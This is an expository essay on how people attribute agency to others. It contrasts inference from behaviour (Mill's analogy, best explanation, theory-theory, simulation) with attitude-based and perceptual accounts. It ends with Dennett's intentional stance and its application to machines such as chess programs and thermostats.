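# Attributing agency to other minds: adopting an attitude or inferring from behaviour

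## What the two accounts disagree about

To attribute agency to something is to take it to act on goals and beliefs about the world. People constantly attribute agency to one another, often to animals, and increasingly to machines. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what this involves. On one family of accounts, people infer an unobservable mind from observable behaviour. On the other, they adopt an attitude towards the person, animal or machine, meaning a way of treating or responding to it, and the attribution rests on that attitude.

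A woman is running along the pavement towards a bus stop when a bus turns the corner behind her. She looks back at it, raises an arm and speeds up. An onlooker thinks that the woman wants to catch the bus.

The onlooker may have inferred from her direction, her pace, the look back and the raised arm that she wanted to board the bus and believed it would go without her if she walked. Nobody can see that desire or that belief, so the inference also relied on general knowledge about people, for instance that those who want something and believe it is about to leave tend to hurry. The conclusion stays open to correction. If she runs straight past the stop, the onlooker will drop it and look for another desire that would explain the running.

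Or perhaps no inference came first. The onlooker saw someone running for a bus and responded to her by stepping aside, putting a foot in the door, or getting annoyed with a driver who pulled away. On this description, the onlooker never saw just a moving body and wondered what explained its movement. The thought that she wants the bus is part of a way of dealing with people that the onlooker already had before seeing her.

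Both descriptions fit everything that happened in the street, and according to both, she wants to catch the bus. They disagree about whether we come to think so by adopting an attitude toward her or by inferring it from her behaviour.

### Agency, folk psychology and consciousness

Philosophers usually use "agency" to mean the capacity to act intentionally, though in a very loose sense anything that brings about a change is an agent, including acid corroding metal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory, which builds on Donald Davidson's work, is causal. On this theory, a woman's running is an action because a desire and a belief of hers caused it in the right way and made it sensible from her point of view. A knee that jerks under a doctor's hammer also has a cause, but it has no aim, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise distinguishes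 action from reflex by its aim.

The two families of accounts disagree partly about whether agency needs inner causes, which Davidson's theory already includes. The looser definition, acting for goals in light of how one takes the world to be, is compatible with thinking that this "taking" is a pattern in behaviour or that it is a representation in the head. It also doesn't require agents to care about their own motives and want to have some desires and not others, as Harry Frankfurt required of persons, so a dog chasing a ball counts as an agent without doing either.

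Attribution can be an action as well as a thought or a remark. A driver who waits for the woman has attributed a goal to her just as much as the onlooker who comments on it.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what others do by their beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. Hutto, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, gives two examples: a man left a party because he believed that the host had insulted him, and a woman will head for a cabin in the woods because she wants peace and quiet. Each explanation mentions one mental state but makes sense only if the person has others too (the woman must also believe that the cabin is quiet). Other names for the practice tend to imply a view of how it works. Psychologists often call it "theory of mind", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* begins by cautioning that the phrase presupposes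 that people understand each other by means of a theory.

Whether the woman has a goal and a view of her surroundings is a separate question from whether she is conscious, that is, whether running for a bus feels like anything to her. In human beings the two answers go together so regularly that people rarely ask the questions separately, and the traditional discussion of other minds treats thoughts and feelings together. The philosophy of action mostly leaves feeling out. Its standard theory defines an agent by functional organisation, meaning which inner states would cause which movements. Hornsby (1998), in *Agents’ experience and knowledge*, points out how narrow the subject becomes when philosophers forget that agents are conscious subjects. That may be a fair complaint about theories of human action, but separating the two questions is useful for attribution because the evidence differs.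 Something that goes round obstacles and tries a second route when the first fails has given evidence of a goal but so far none of feeling, whereas a creature in pain might do very little.

### What each family claims

On an inference-based account, people attribute agency, or can justify attributing it, by reasoning from observed behaviour to unobserved mental states. The leading recent version is theory-theory, which holds that folk psychology works like a scientific theory that posits beliefs and desires as hidden causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025), the observer must at least represent an attitude (wanting), its content (to be on a bus) and how attitudes are connected (someone who wants to be on the bus, and believes it is about to leave, will run).

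On an attitude-based account, the attribution rests on a stance or way of responding that the observer brings.

Most people who see the woman will report that they just saw what she was up to, without drawing any inference. This is weak evidence against theory-theorists who work with psychologists, because they do not expect people to notice the inference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the theory is tacit, somewhat as a speaker's knowledge of grammar is, and that the inferences that depend on it are automatic and unconscious. This reply makes their claim harder to test. If people cannot observe the process in themselves, theory-theorists need other evidence that it has the structure of an inference, such as errors of the kind that a false premise would produce.

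One can deny that people infer other minds without holding that they adopt an attitude, since several philosophers hold that people perceive other minds. John McDowell argues that one can literally perceive in someone's face that he is in pain. Fred Dretske holds, more modestly, that one can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, provided that Tom would not look angry unless he was, just as one can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. These are still accounts of how people come to know something. Stanley Cavell, by contrast, took the basic relation to another person to be acknowledgement, which is a matter of how one acts towards them and not a kind of knowledge. Dretske combined elements of both accounts, since he thought that one can know what another person feels but only presume that she is a thinking, feeling being.

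### The problem of other minds and the three questions inside it

The inferential account owes much of its appeal to the old puzzle of how I know that you have thoughts and feelings. I seem to know my own directly, without evidence, but yours only through what you say and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces the problem to this asymmetry and includes A. J. Ayer's argument that no new faculty could remove it. Ayer wrote that telepathy "is no better than the telephone" in this respect, because if it let me have your experiences, they would then be my experiences, and I would be no closer to yours.

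Anita Avramides separates a thin doubt about other minds from a thick one. The thin doubt is the everyday worry of being wrong about what someone thinks or feels. For example, maybe the woman is late for work and the bus has nothing to do with it. The thick doubt is that she, like everyone else, might be an automaton with no mind at all. More evidence of the usual kind can settle the thin doubt but not the thick one, because an automaton that moved exactly as she does would supply the same evidence. There is also a conceptual puzzle, which Thomas Nagel thought more interesting: if I learned what pain is from my own case, it is unclear how I can even form the idea of a pain that I do not feel.

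Three questions sit inside all this, and writers on both sides slide between them.

- Process: what went on in the onlooker between seeing the woman and thinking that she wanted the bus? Psychologists can run experiments on this.
- Justification: if someone challenged the onlooker, what would entitle the onlooker to the thought?
- Truth: what is it about the woman that makes it the case that she wants to catch the bus?

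In 2006, Alvin Goldman distinguished the descriptive problem, which concerns process, from the normative problem, which concerns justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds explains that someone working on the descriptive problem can also set aside the metaphysics of mental states.

Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. The onlooker's thought could have arisen almost by reflex and still have good grounds, if there is a sound inference to it that nobody performed. The process can also work normally when the attribution is false, as when people watch a film of moving geometric shapes and describe the shapes as having motives. Theorists may still argue for a connection. Adam Morton, who gave theory-theory its name, counts its new approach to the problem of other minds among its attractions. If everyday attribution already resembles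 science, then whatever justifies a physicist in believing in electrons might justify the onlooker in believing in desires. But this argument from process to justification also needs the premise that the everyday theory is a good one.

### Two kinds of attitude

The word "attitude" covers two different ideas. One is a stance that an observer adopts to predict behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance as a strategy in which the observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer can switch between this strategy and others, such as predicting from physics, whenever convenient. The strategy is judged by whether its predictions succeed, and if they keep failing, the observer should try a different one.

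The other idea is of an attitude we have without choosing it. Ludwig Wittgenstein contrasted having an attitude towards a soul with holding the opinion that someone has one. Säätelä, in *Human Beings and Automatons*, objects even to the phrase "taking an attitude" here, because nobody takes up this attitude or can drop it at will. P. F. Strawson's participant attitude, the readiness to resent, thank and argue with people, is similar. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he allows that we can view a normal adult with detachment for a while, as a case to manage or treat, but holds that our general commitment to dealing with people as participants is part of the framework of human life and is not itself open to review.

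Cerbone (2019), in *All Souls*, argues that Wittgenstein's remark can be read in two ways that sound alike but mean very different things. On the first reading, the attitude is the background against which particular opinions about a person make sense. On the second, which Cerbone illustrates with Dennett, it is a predictive stance.

Dennett's intentional stance and Strawson's participant attitude are better distinguished by their purpose than by whether people choose them, since Dennett grants that people use the intentional stance on one another habitually and without effort. Only the intentional stance is meant for predicting behaviour. A person can also take the intentional stance without the participant attitude. A negotiator who is merely handling a hostage-taker has taken up what Strawson calls the objective attitude and has no thought of reasoning with the man or forgiving him, yet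 the negotiator carefully works out the man's beliefs and desires. So withdrawing the participant attitude from someone does not amount to denying that he is an agent, and Strawson, whose subject was moral responsibility, never claimed that it did.

### Where the views meet and where they miss each other

The table sorts the main views by the question that each mainly answers.

| View | Main question | Answer |
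|---|---|---|
| Argument from analogy | Justification | Others resemble me in body and behaviour, so they probably have minds as I do |
| Best explanation | Justification | Minds explain what others do better than any rival hypothesis |
| Theory-theory | Process | We apply a theory, mostly without noticing, whose hidden causes are mental states |
| Dennett | Truth | Whatever the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs |
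| Wittgenstein | Justification | Our response to people comes before any opinion, so there is no general belief to justify |
| Strawson | Justification | We can question particular reactions to people, but not the whole practice of reacting to them |

The two accounts disagree mainly about justification. Defenders of the argument from analogy and of inference to the best explanation offer grounds for believing in other minds, while Wittgenstein and Strawson deny that our dealings with people rest on such grounds or need any.

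Theory-theory and Dennett's view are compatible, despite their contrasting labels. People might use a theory to attribute beliefs, and predictive success might make those attributions true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on folk psychology classes Dennett's view as a "light-duty" theory-theory, on which everyday talk of beliefs carries no commitment to separate inner items that cause behaviour. "Heavy-duty" theory-theorists accept that commitment.

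It is harder to say what theory-theory and Wittgenstein disagree about. Säätelä insists that the attitude towards a soul belongs to the grammar of our concept of a person, and is not a psychological stance or special mode of perception. If so, no experiment on how quickly people detect goals could count for or against it. But Säätelä also writes that we see actions and expressions directly, without first observing bodily movements and then interpreting them. That sounds like a claim about process, which a psychologist could test. Accounts based on an unchosen attitude repeatedly have to choose between drawing support from such evidence and being immune to it.

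The attitude account does allow for inference in unusual circumstances. Cerbone imagines a carnival where living statues, people paid to stand still, are mixed in with mechanical figures that look just like them. A father studies one, notices a slight strain around the eyes, and tells his son that he believes this one is not an automaton. His remark reports a conclusion from evidence, and it makes sense at the carnival, though it would make no sense at the bus stop.

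### Why machines make the dispute pressing

The choice between these accounts rarely affects whether we attribute agency to other human beings, because they usually meet the criteria of every account. They have bodies and brains like ours, their behaviour makes sense, the intentional stance predicts it well, and people respond to them as persons.

A machine can satisfy some of these conditions without the others. Dennett's examples include a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because it "knows" that taking it would lose it a rook, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. The argument from analogy is weaker for machines, because a machine may act as we do while having nothing like our bodies. An argument from best explanation has to beat the rival explanation that engineers built the machine to behave this way, which hardly arises with people.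 Kim Sterelny has argued that even with animals, simpler drives can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Davidson's proposal that only creatures with language have beliefs once excluded all machines, but it is much less useful as a boundary now that chatbots write fluent prose.

The two accounts disagree most sharply about what makes an attribution of agency true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, Dennett thinks it appropriate to ascribe mental states when doing so supports successful predictions, while most defenders of the standard theory also require the system to have the right internal states with the right contents. Someone who accepts Dennett's test can credit a chess program with goals on the strength of its games, but a realist needs evidence about its internal states. The unchosen attitude doesn't readily settle the question either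 way, because it developed among human beings, and we would have to observe people to learn whether they come to have it towards a machine they talk to every day. Even if they did, Säätelä's caution would apply that having an attitude towards a soul does not make something a person, just as my attitude to a fly does not make the fly alive.

Avramides's thick doubt also changes when the other mind is a chatbot's. A person deciding how far to trust a chatbot may have to ask whether it has any goals at all, which nobody at the bus stop seriously wonders about the woman. In one respect this person is better off than Ayer's telepathist, because engineers can record the system's internal activity while it works. Dennett and the realists disagree about whether anything the engineers find could overturn an attribution of goals that predicts the chatbot's behaviour well.

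## Arguments that we infer minds from behaviour

An inference from behaviour to minds needs a premise that connects the two. Philosophers have tried to base such a premise on what each of us knows from our own case, or on how well mental states explain what people do. Either premise, if true, would justify the belief in other minds.

### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the argument its classic form in 1865. He asked what evidence I have that the "walking and speaking figures" around me have sensations and thoughts. De Bruin (2010), in *Mind in practice*, quotes his answer at length. It relies on a sequence with three links: something happens to my body, I feel something, and I behave in a certain way. I burn my hand, it hurts and I cry out. In other people I can observe only the beginning and the end of the sequence. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

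1. In my own case, certain changes in my body cause feelings, and the feelings cause certain behaviour.
2. In my own case, the bodily changes would not produce the behaviour without the feelings.
3. Other people have bodies like mine, and the same changes in their bodies regularly lead to the same behaviour.
4. So something in them must connect the bodily change to the behaviour.
5. That something is either a feeling like mine or something else, in which case they are automatons.
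6. If it is a feeling, they fall under a generalisation that I already know to be true of myself, and nothing forces me to suppose anything else.
7. So other people probably have feelings like mine.

Mill thought Newton had reasoned the same way when he concluded that one force keeps the planets in orbit and makes apples fall. Newton had to prove only that nobody needed to suppose another force, not that no other force could do it.

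Around the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers turned against the argument. Some complained that nobody can check its conclusion. If I infer from smoke that there is a fire behind a hill, I can walk round and look, but it is logically impossible for me to observe your pain directly and find that it is yours. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied in 1972 that this is true but not obviously relevant. If I could verify a conclusion directly, I could also refute it directly, so if being able to verify it counted in favour of the argument, being able to refute it would count equally against it. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on other minds, Hyslop adds that scientists cannot directly check many of their hypotheses either. Their obstacle is practical rather than logical, but it is hard to see why that should affect how strongly the evidence supports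 a hypothesis.

The objection that Mill generalises from one case has been more damaging. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, quotes John Dupré, who compares this to finding a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make noises. Ayer replied that I have observed many correlations between my mental states and my behaviour, in all sorts of circumstances. But these correlations all occur in me, and as Sober (2000) puts it in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, thousands of draws from one urn do not tell you what is in another.

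Hyslop and Jackson found a further fault in Ayer's reply. Some of what I do, such as twitching in my sleep, goes with no mental state that I can observe. So my observations support only the conclusion that many instances of human behaviour go with mental states. This could be true even if half the people at the bus stop had no mental states. But Mill needs to conclude that each body behaving much as mine does has a mind.

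Hyslop and Jackson argued that one case can be enough if it establishes a causal link. We need many cases only when a single one leaves it unclear what caused what, and they thought that I can find out from my own case that mental states cause behaviour. Hyslop later objected that the same effect can have different causes, so your behaviour might have a purely physical cause even though mine does not. He proposed to argue from the brain instead. If certain states of my brain cause my pain, the same states of your brain should cause pain in you, because like causes have like effects. That principle is much safer than assuming that like effects have like causes, but the argument now depends mainly on the similarity of our brains rather than our behaviour.

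Benham thinks that critics have mistaken the argument from analogy for a generalisation from a sample. The strength of an analogy depends on how many relevant similarities two things share, not on the number of cases. For example, we readily draw conclusions about gold from an experiment on a single lump. This example works because we already know that lumps of gold differ very little, but whether people differ in having minds is the point at issue. Benham grants that the hard part is deciding which similarities are relevant, since a person and a table both have three dimensions and nobody infers from this that the table thinks.

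Sober argues that no analogy works without background assumptions. I can sensibly infer that you have a navel from the fact that I have one, but not that you own a purple bow tie from the fact that I do. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must come from something else I know. Sober suggests that common descent can provide the background assumption for inferences about minds. Suppose that chimpanzees and human beings share some behaviour, that a particular mental state produces it in us, and that remote ancestors of both species lacked the behaviour. If the same mental state produces it in chimpanzees, a single evolutionary change in a common ancestor could explain the behaviour in both species. If some other mechanism produces it in chimpanzees, there must have been at least two changes, so the hypothesis of a shared mental state is simpler.

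This is only a reason to favour the shared state, and it requires that both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, so it doesn't support the idea that slave-making ants have human motives. The argument is strongest for close relatives, and my closest relatives are other people. It therefore gives me a reason to think that I am typical, which Mill's version lacked. Someone who doubts only other minds has no reason to reject the biology behind this argument, although someone who doubts everything will reject it.

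Norman Malcolm's 1958 objection is harder to answer because it concerns the first premise. To know that my feelings cause my behaviour, I must know what feelings are, and Mill seems to assume that I learn this from my own case. Malcolm called that assumption a "fundamental error". He drew on Wittgenstein's argument that if I gave the word "pain" its meaning by attending to something only I could observe, there would be no difference between using the word correctly and only thinking that I did. The assumption also leads to Nagel's puzzle about how I could form the idea of a pain that I do not feel. If I could not form it, the analogy would not help, because I need that idea before I can infer that someone else is in pain.

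Neither Ayer's many correlations nor Hyslop and Jackson's causal link answers this, since both presuppose the premise. Hyslop regards the reliance on one's own case as the argument's strength. A defender might separate the meaning of the word "pain" from the evidence, and say that I learned the word from other people but learned what pain makes a person do by being in pain. This seems to me the best reply available, but the people who taught me the word must have been able to tell when I was in pain, and the analogy does not explain how they could tell.

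### Minds as the best explanation

In 1984 Robert Pargetter tried to justify the belief in other minds without comparing others to oneself. Stemmer (1987), in *The Hypothesis of Other Minds*, describes Pargetter's example of a man clutching a deep cut in his hand. The man looks pale, groans, and says that his hand hurts. According to Pargetter, the best explanation is that the man is in pain, much as electrons are the best explanation of what physicists observe.

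An explanation is best only in comparison with others, and Pargetter considers three rivals to the explanation that other people have minds like mine. God might be controlling other people like puppets. I might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes. Or other people might have mental states of an entirely different kind from mine. He rejects all three as implausible.

His argument has an advantage over the argument from analogy when the mind is unfamiliar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can support belief in the minds of animals, or of people with unusual conditions, whose behaviour or feelings may be quite unlike mine. An analogy gets weaker as the resemblance decreases, but a dog's desire for the ball can explain what the dog does even if no human has ever behaved that way.

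Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor had already defended the idea behind this in 1965, against followers of Wittgenstein who held that behaviour is a "criterion" of mental states. On that view, the link between scratching and itching is part of what we mean by "itch". The link is looser than logical entailment, but we don't discover it by observation. Chihara and Fodor took their opponents to assume that if I can tell that someone itches because he is scratching, then scratching must either be a criterion of itching or correlate with it. They replied that there is a third option, which physicists use when they detect particles. The physicist's inference is justified by the "simplicity, plausibility and predictive adequacy" of a whole system of explanation, rather than by any single correlation.

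Chihara and Fodor also reply to Malcolm, agreeing with him that children do not learn what pain is by looking inward. In their view, a child learning to talk picks up a network of connections between mental states and behaviour, and learns (or is perhaps born able) to use it to explain what people do. Critics object that this treats mental states only as explanatory devices and leaves out what it is like to have them.

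Andrew Melnyk made a related objection to Pargetter in 1994. He argued that the behaviour ordinary people can observe is not enough on its own to make belief in other minds reasonable. The groans and the clutched hand may be evidence of some inner state that damage causes and that makes the man protect his hand, but they do not indicate that the state hurts. I know about the hurting because I have been in pain, whereas physicists do not depend on anything comparable when they infer electrons. Benham reaches the same conclusion by comparing a conscious cause with an unconscious one. Both might predict the groaning equally well, but my own experience makes the conscious cause more probable at the outset.

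Stemmer objects to Pargetter's hypothesis that pain explains the man's groaning. Severing certain nerve pathways often reduces groaning, so a full explanation of the man's behaviour must mention his nervous system. Once it does, it no longer needs to mention pain. The man's cut causes a neural state, which causes the groaning and even the words "I am in pain". This hypothesis predicts everything that Pargetter's does and posits fewer unobserved things, so it is better by the ordinary standards of science.

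One reply is that the pain and the neural state are the same thing, or that "pain" is just our name for whatever state plays this role. Stemmer's hypothesis would then describe the man's pain in other words. Hyslop objects that we cannot assume such a theory of mind, because to know that it is true of people in general, we would already have to know that other people have minds. Another reply uses Melnyk's point. I know that in my own case a feeling accompanies the neural state. If the same state occurs in everyone else without any feeling, I am the exception, which is very close to one of the rivals that Pargetter rejected.

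I think Melnyk is right about feelings, but his objection has much less force against inferring agency. To explain why the woman is running, the onlooker has to suppose that she has one state that directs her towards the bus and another that registers where it is, and behaviour is good evidence for both. The explanation works whether or not either state feels like anything. Melnyk thought that a complete answer to the problem of other minds would probably have to combine several approaches.

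### A machine that behaves like us

Now suppose the figure running for the bus is a machine. It looks back, raises an arm and speeds up exactly as the woman did, but it has motors instead of muscles and a computer instead of a brain.

The argument from analogy loses most of its force when applied to a machine, because Mill's third premise requires a body like mine. Hyslop's version is weaker still, because it depends on similar brain states, which the machine lacks. Sober considers two creatures that behave alike but differ physically inside. The second creature's physical state might be a different form of the same mental state, or it might produce the behaviour in some other way, and simplicity no longer favours either explanation. The argument from descent does not apply, because the machine shares no ancestors with us, but none of these objections shows that the machine lacks a mind.

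Benham thinks that many of us are less comfortable explaining robots' behaviour by mental states than people's, and that this supports the argument from analogy. If we relied only on the best explanation, we should be equally comfortable with both. Our reluctance makes sense if we also consider how similar robots are to ourselves.

When a machine runs along the pavement after a bus, we can infer that it has a goal only after ruling out explanations that mention its engineers. One of them may have recorded a human runner and programmed the machine to replay the movements whenever its camera picks up a bus. This would explain the chase without giving the machine a goal. If it is right, the machine will run into a van parked across the pavement, and will chase the bus even if a sign says the bus is out of service. If the machine instead goes round the van, reads the sign and sets off for the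 railway station, the recording explanation is wrong. The remaining explanations all include something that represents where the machine is going and something that keeps track of how to get there.

The case that the machine has goals gets stronger as rival explanations fail, and this can happen without the machine becoming any more like us, but the case that it has feelings doesn't get stronger in the same way. The engineers can in principle explain every movement by the program and the motors, just as Stemmer wanted to explain the behaviour of the man with the cut hand without appealing to feelings. I could reply that the man's bodily state comes with a feeling when it occurs in me, but I can't say that about the machine's state.

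### Theory and simulation

Theory-theory and simulation theory are accounts of how people attribute mental states to others in everyday life. People who see a woman at a bus stop don't go through Mill's premises or consider whether God is controlling her movements.

Theory-theorists agree that people apply a body of knowledge about minds, but disagree about where it comes from. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff think children build it the way scientists build theories, and replace it when too many of its predictions fail. Alan Leslie thinks it belongs to an innate mechanism that matures in the second year of life and turns information about behaviour into descriptions of what people believe or pretend.

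Both groups have to explain a result that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner first obtained in 1983. In the best-known version of their test, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave. Another puppet moves the toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children of four or five usually point to where Sally left it, while many three-year-olds point to where it is now. On the first view, the older children have acquired a better theory that allows for false beliefs. On Leslie's view, the younger ones already have the concept of belief but cannot yet suppress their default assumption that people's beliefs are true.

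If people use a theory to understand minds, gaps in it should lead them to make the same mistakes about themselves as about others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two experiments that found this pattern. Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet packet that turned out to contain a pencil, then asked what a friend would think was inside and what they had thought before it was opened. Children who answered wrongly about the friend tended to answer wrongly about themselves too. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared adults' reports of what had influenced their own reactions with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. The reports matched the guesses and were just as inaccurate.

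This is a problem for the view that Mill's argument describes how people really think, because if we began from our own minds, we should know them better than other people's. But children can say whether they know something before they can say whether others do, which suggests that we have some access to our own minds that doesn't depend on a theory.

Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986, doesn't require most of this knowledge. To predict whether the woman will wave at the driver, I pretend to want what she wants and see what she sees. I then make a decision based on these pretended states, without acting on it, and expect her to do what I decided. I don't need a theory of how people decide, because I use my own decision-making to predict hers.

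Some steps in simulation are inferences and others are not. Choosing what to pretend often is, since I have to work out from her situation what she probably wants, and Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of simulation, accepts that theory can help here. Running my own decision-making is not an inference about her. The last step, attributing my decision to her, is an inference on Goldman's account, because I notice the result in myself and project it onto her on the assumption that we are alike. That is why de Bruin says that simulation theory keeps a version of the argument from analogy, whereas theory-theory drops the analogy and keeps the inference. Gordon tries to avoid the last step too, by saying that I should imagine being her rather than imagine myself in her place, so that there is no result of mine to transfer.

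Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued against simulation theory by pointing to some systematic mistakes that people make in predicting others. These mistakes are easy to explain if people rely on a theory with a gap in it. A simulation should give the right answer whenever my decision-making works like yours and I have pretended the right things, and both conditions seem to hold in the experiments they cite. Defenders of simulation dispute this, and most researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation.

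We may sometimes predict what people will do without attributing mental states to them. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, describes and then criticises the view that we often do this by "smart behaviour-reading". Suppose Jill, in running clothes and out of breath, is filling a glass at the tap. I could infer that she is thirsty and so will drink, or I could simply have learned that people in that state who fill glasses drink from them. If we usually use the second method, most everyday prediction involves no inference to minds. Borg objects that, at least among human beings, reading behaviour succeeds only against a background of attributed mental states. The example supports this objection to some extent, because if Jill had been filling the glass for a friend, the same movements would have led to something else, and it is natural to explain the difference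 by what she intended.

### Seeing that someone is angry

McDowell, Dretske and the German phenomenologist Max Scheler reject the assumption that we perceive only behaviour. Scheler wrote in 1913 that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter and with his shame in his blushing. He thought the argument from analogy wrongly assumes that a mind at first knows only itself and that we have no direct access to other minds. Scheler saw a person's body as a field of expression, so he thought that describing a smile as mere movement leaves out what it expresses.

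If an actor pretending to be angry can look exactly like a man who is angry, it seems that I only ever see how people look, and must infer that they are angry.

McDowell denies that this follows. A man's behaviour either expresses his anger or only appears to, and I may be unable to tell which. But when it does express his anger, I see more than a look he could have had without being angry. My ability to recognise anger is fallible, but on McDowell's view that doesn't reduce what I see when it works.

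Dretske deals with pretence by requiring that Tom would not look angry unless he was. Judgements by Tom's wife may meet this condition when a stranger's do not. If Tom tends to fake rage for fun, even a correct judgement that he is angry may fall short of knowledge.

In Scheler's example of a crying child, a person can see the child's face without seeing any distress in it, or see the distress and remain unmoved. The example does not account for a child who is pretending. Søren Overgaard, who defends a similar view, says that anger is visible when it is genuine. Hyslop replies that I can see genuine anger without seeing that it is genuine, which is what I would need to know. The same reply applies to McDowell. I find it more convincing against a claim to answer the sceptic than against the modest claim that we sometimes know what people feel by looking.

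Defenders of inference can also give the theory-theorists' reply that the inference is automatic and goes unnoticed. Mill made a similar point about material objects, holding that long repetition can make an inference impossible to distinguish from a direct intuition. Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that we learn about even our own judgements and decisions by rapid unconscious interpretation, although this knowledge seems as direct as any.

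However, speed alone doesn't show that people inferred a mind. In an experiment that Borg describes, people counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when the picture included a human figure facing only some of the dots, as though they couldn't help working out what the figure saw. Cecilia Heyes then replaced the figure with an arrow, which presumably nobody credits with a point of view, and found the same delay.

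Dretske and McDowell could accept that unconscious inference is common. Seeing that a cup is on the table also depends on much unconscious processing, and we still call it seeing. Their claims are mainly about what entitles me to say that Tom is angry, so discovering such processing would refute them only if they had also denied that it occurs. Hyslop instead challenges them on entitlement by asking what makes an angry look evidence of anger. He suspects that the answer will have to mention one's own experience.

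Dretske concedes more to the sceptic than McDowell does, since he thinks we only presume that other people have minds. Quassim Cassam, who borrows from both of them, thinks we can know it. If Dretske is right, neither inference nor perception supplies the most basic part of the attribution, and his presumption looks more like what Wittgenstein called an attitude than an opinion. The presumption does no harm with people, because everyone makes it, but it is what is in dispute with a machine. Someone who can tell at a glance that a robot "wants" to recharge may be reading its behaviour correctly and still have no answer to a person who doubts that it wants anything.

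## Dennett's intentional stance

According to Dennett, the robot wants to recharge if we can reliably predict its behaviour in many kinds of situation by assuming that it does. The strength of this test depends on the method of prediction, which he first explained with chess computers.

### Predicting a chess program

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer, and one of its pawns can take your knight. But if the pawn moves, your bishop can capture the computer's rook, which is worth more than a knight. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies for predicting what the computer will do, and called them stances.

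From the physical stance, you would predict the computer's move by finding out its exact physical state and using the laws of physics to trace the currents through its circuits. This would work in principle, even if the computer was damaged, but nobody could do the calculation.

From the design stance, you ignore what the computer is made of and assume that it will work as its designers intended. To predict what it will do, you would read the program and carry out its instructions yourself. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks down. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

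From the intentional stance, you assume that the program is good at chess and ask what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett sets out the steps in *True Believers*, and in this game they go as follows:

1. Decide to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Give it the beliefs it ought to have. The rule is to include every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. So it knows the rules, where each piece stands, and that your bishop will attack the rook once the pawn has moved.
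3. Give it the desires it ought to have. It wants to checkmate you, and as a means to this it wants to keep its more valuable pieces.
4. Predict that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do. It will leave the knight alone.

You still don't know which move it will make instead. But perhaps only half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so you can ignore the rest.

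If the computer does take the knight, you will probably revise step 2 or step 3 before you give up step 1. Maybe it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the threat to its rook, or maybe it has seen a way to checkmate you. Dennett recommends assuming perfect rationality at first and lowering the estimate as the evidence requires. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who hallucinates a snake on a barstool still believes, correctly, that he is in a bar with a barstool in front of him.

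The same steps work for animals. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied how mice behave in mazes. The three stances suit different jobs. In Dennett's example, the same person might take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

### What it takes to be a believer

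In 1971, Dennett said only that we can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them, and he set aside whether they really have any. Ten years later he went further, writing that a believer is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". To have a particular belief is to be a system of this kind whose behavior is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

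Dennett meant the intentional stance to combine two views that seem to exclude each other. The first holds that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter about which observers can only make good guesses. The second holds that it is like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett thinks belief is objective, but that we can detect it only by adopting the stance and seeing whether it succeeds.

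Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about language. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out both what the speaker means and what he believes, a task he called radical interpretation. If the speaker says the same words whenever it rains, they may mean that it is raining, but only if he usually notices the weather and says what he thinks. Davidson argued that the interpreter has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent, because otherwise he could not start. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

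Both philosophers hold that assuming rationality is part of attributing beliefs, and that an ideal interpreter could discover every belief. They disagree about how widely this applies. Davidson was interested in speakers, whereas Dennett applies his strategy to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. Dennett's definition also leaves out the inner causes that Davidson's theory of action requires.

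Dennett's definition excludes anything whose behaviour we can't predict better by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Without this condition, the definition would seem to include a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. This interpretation doesn't help anyone predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew it would stay where it was and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

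A thermostat is harder to exclude, since we can predict its behaviour a little by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But it has no concept of a room or of heat. If we connected the same device to a water tank or a train, it would control the water level or the speed instead, so we can say only that it "believes" something is too low and "wants" it higher.

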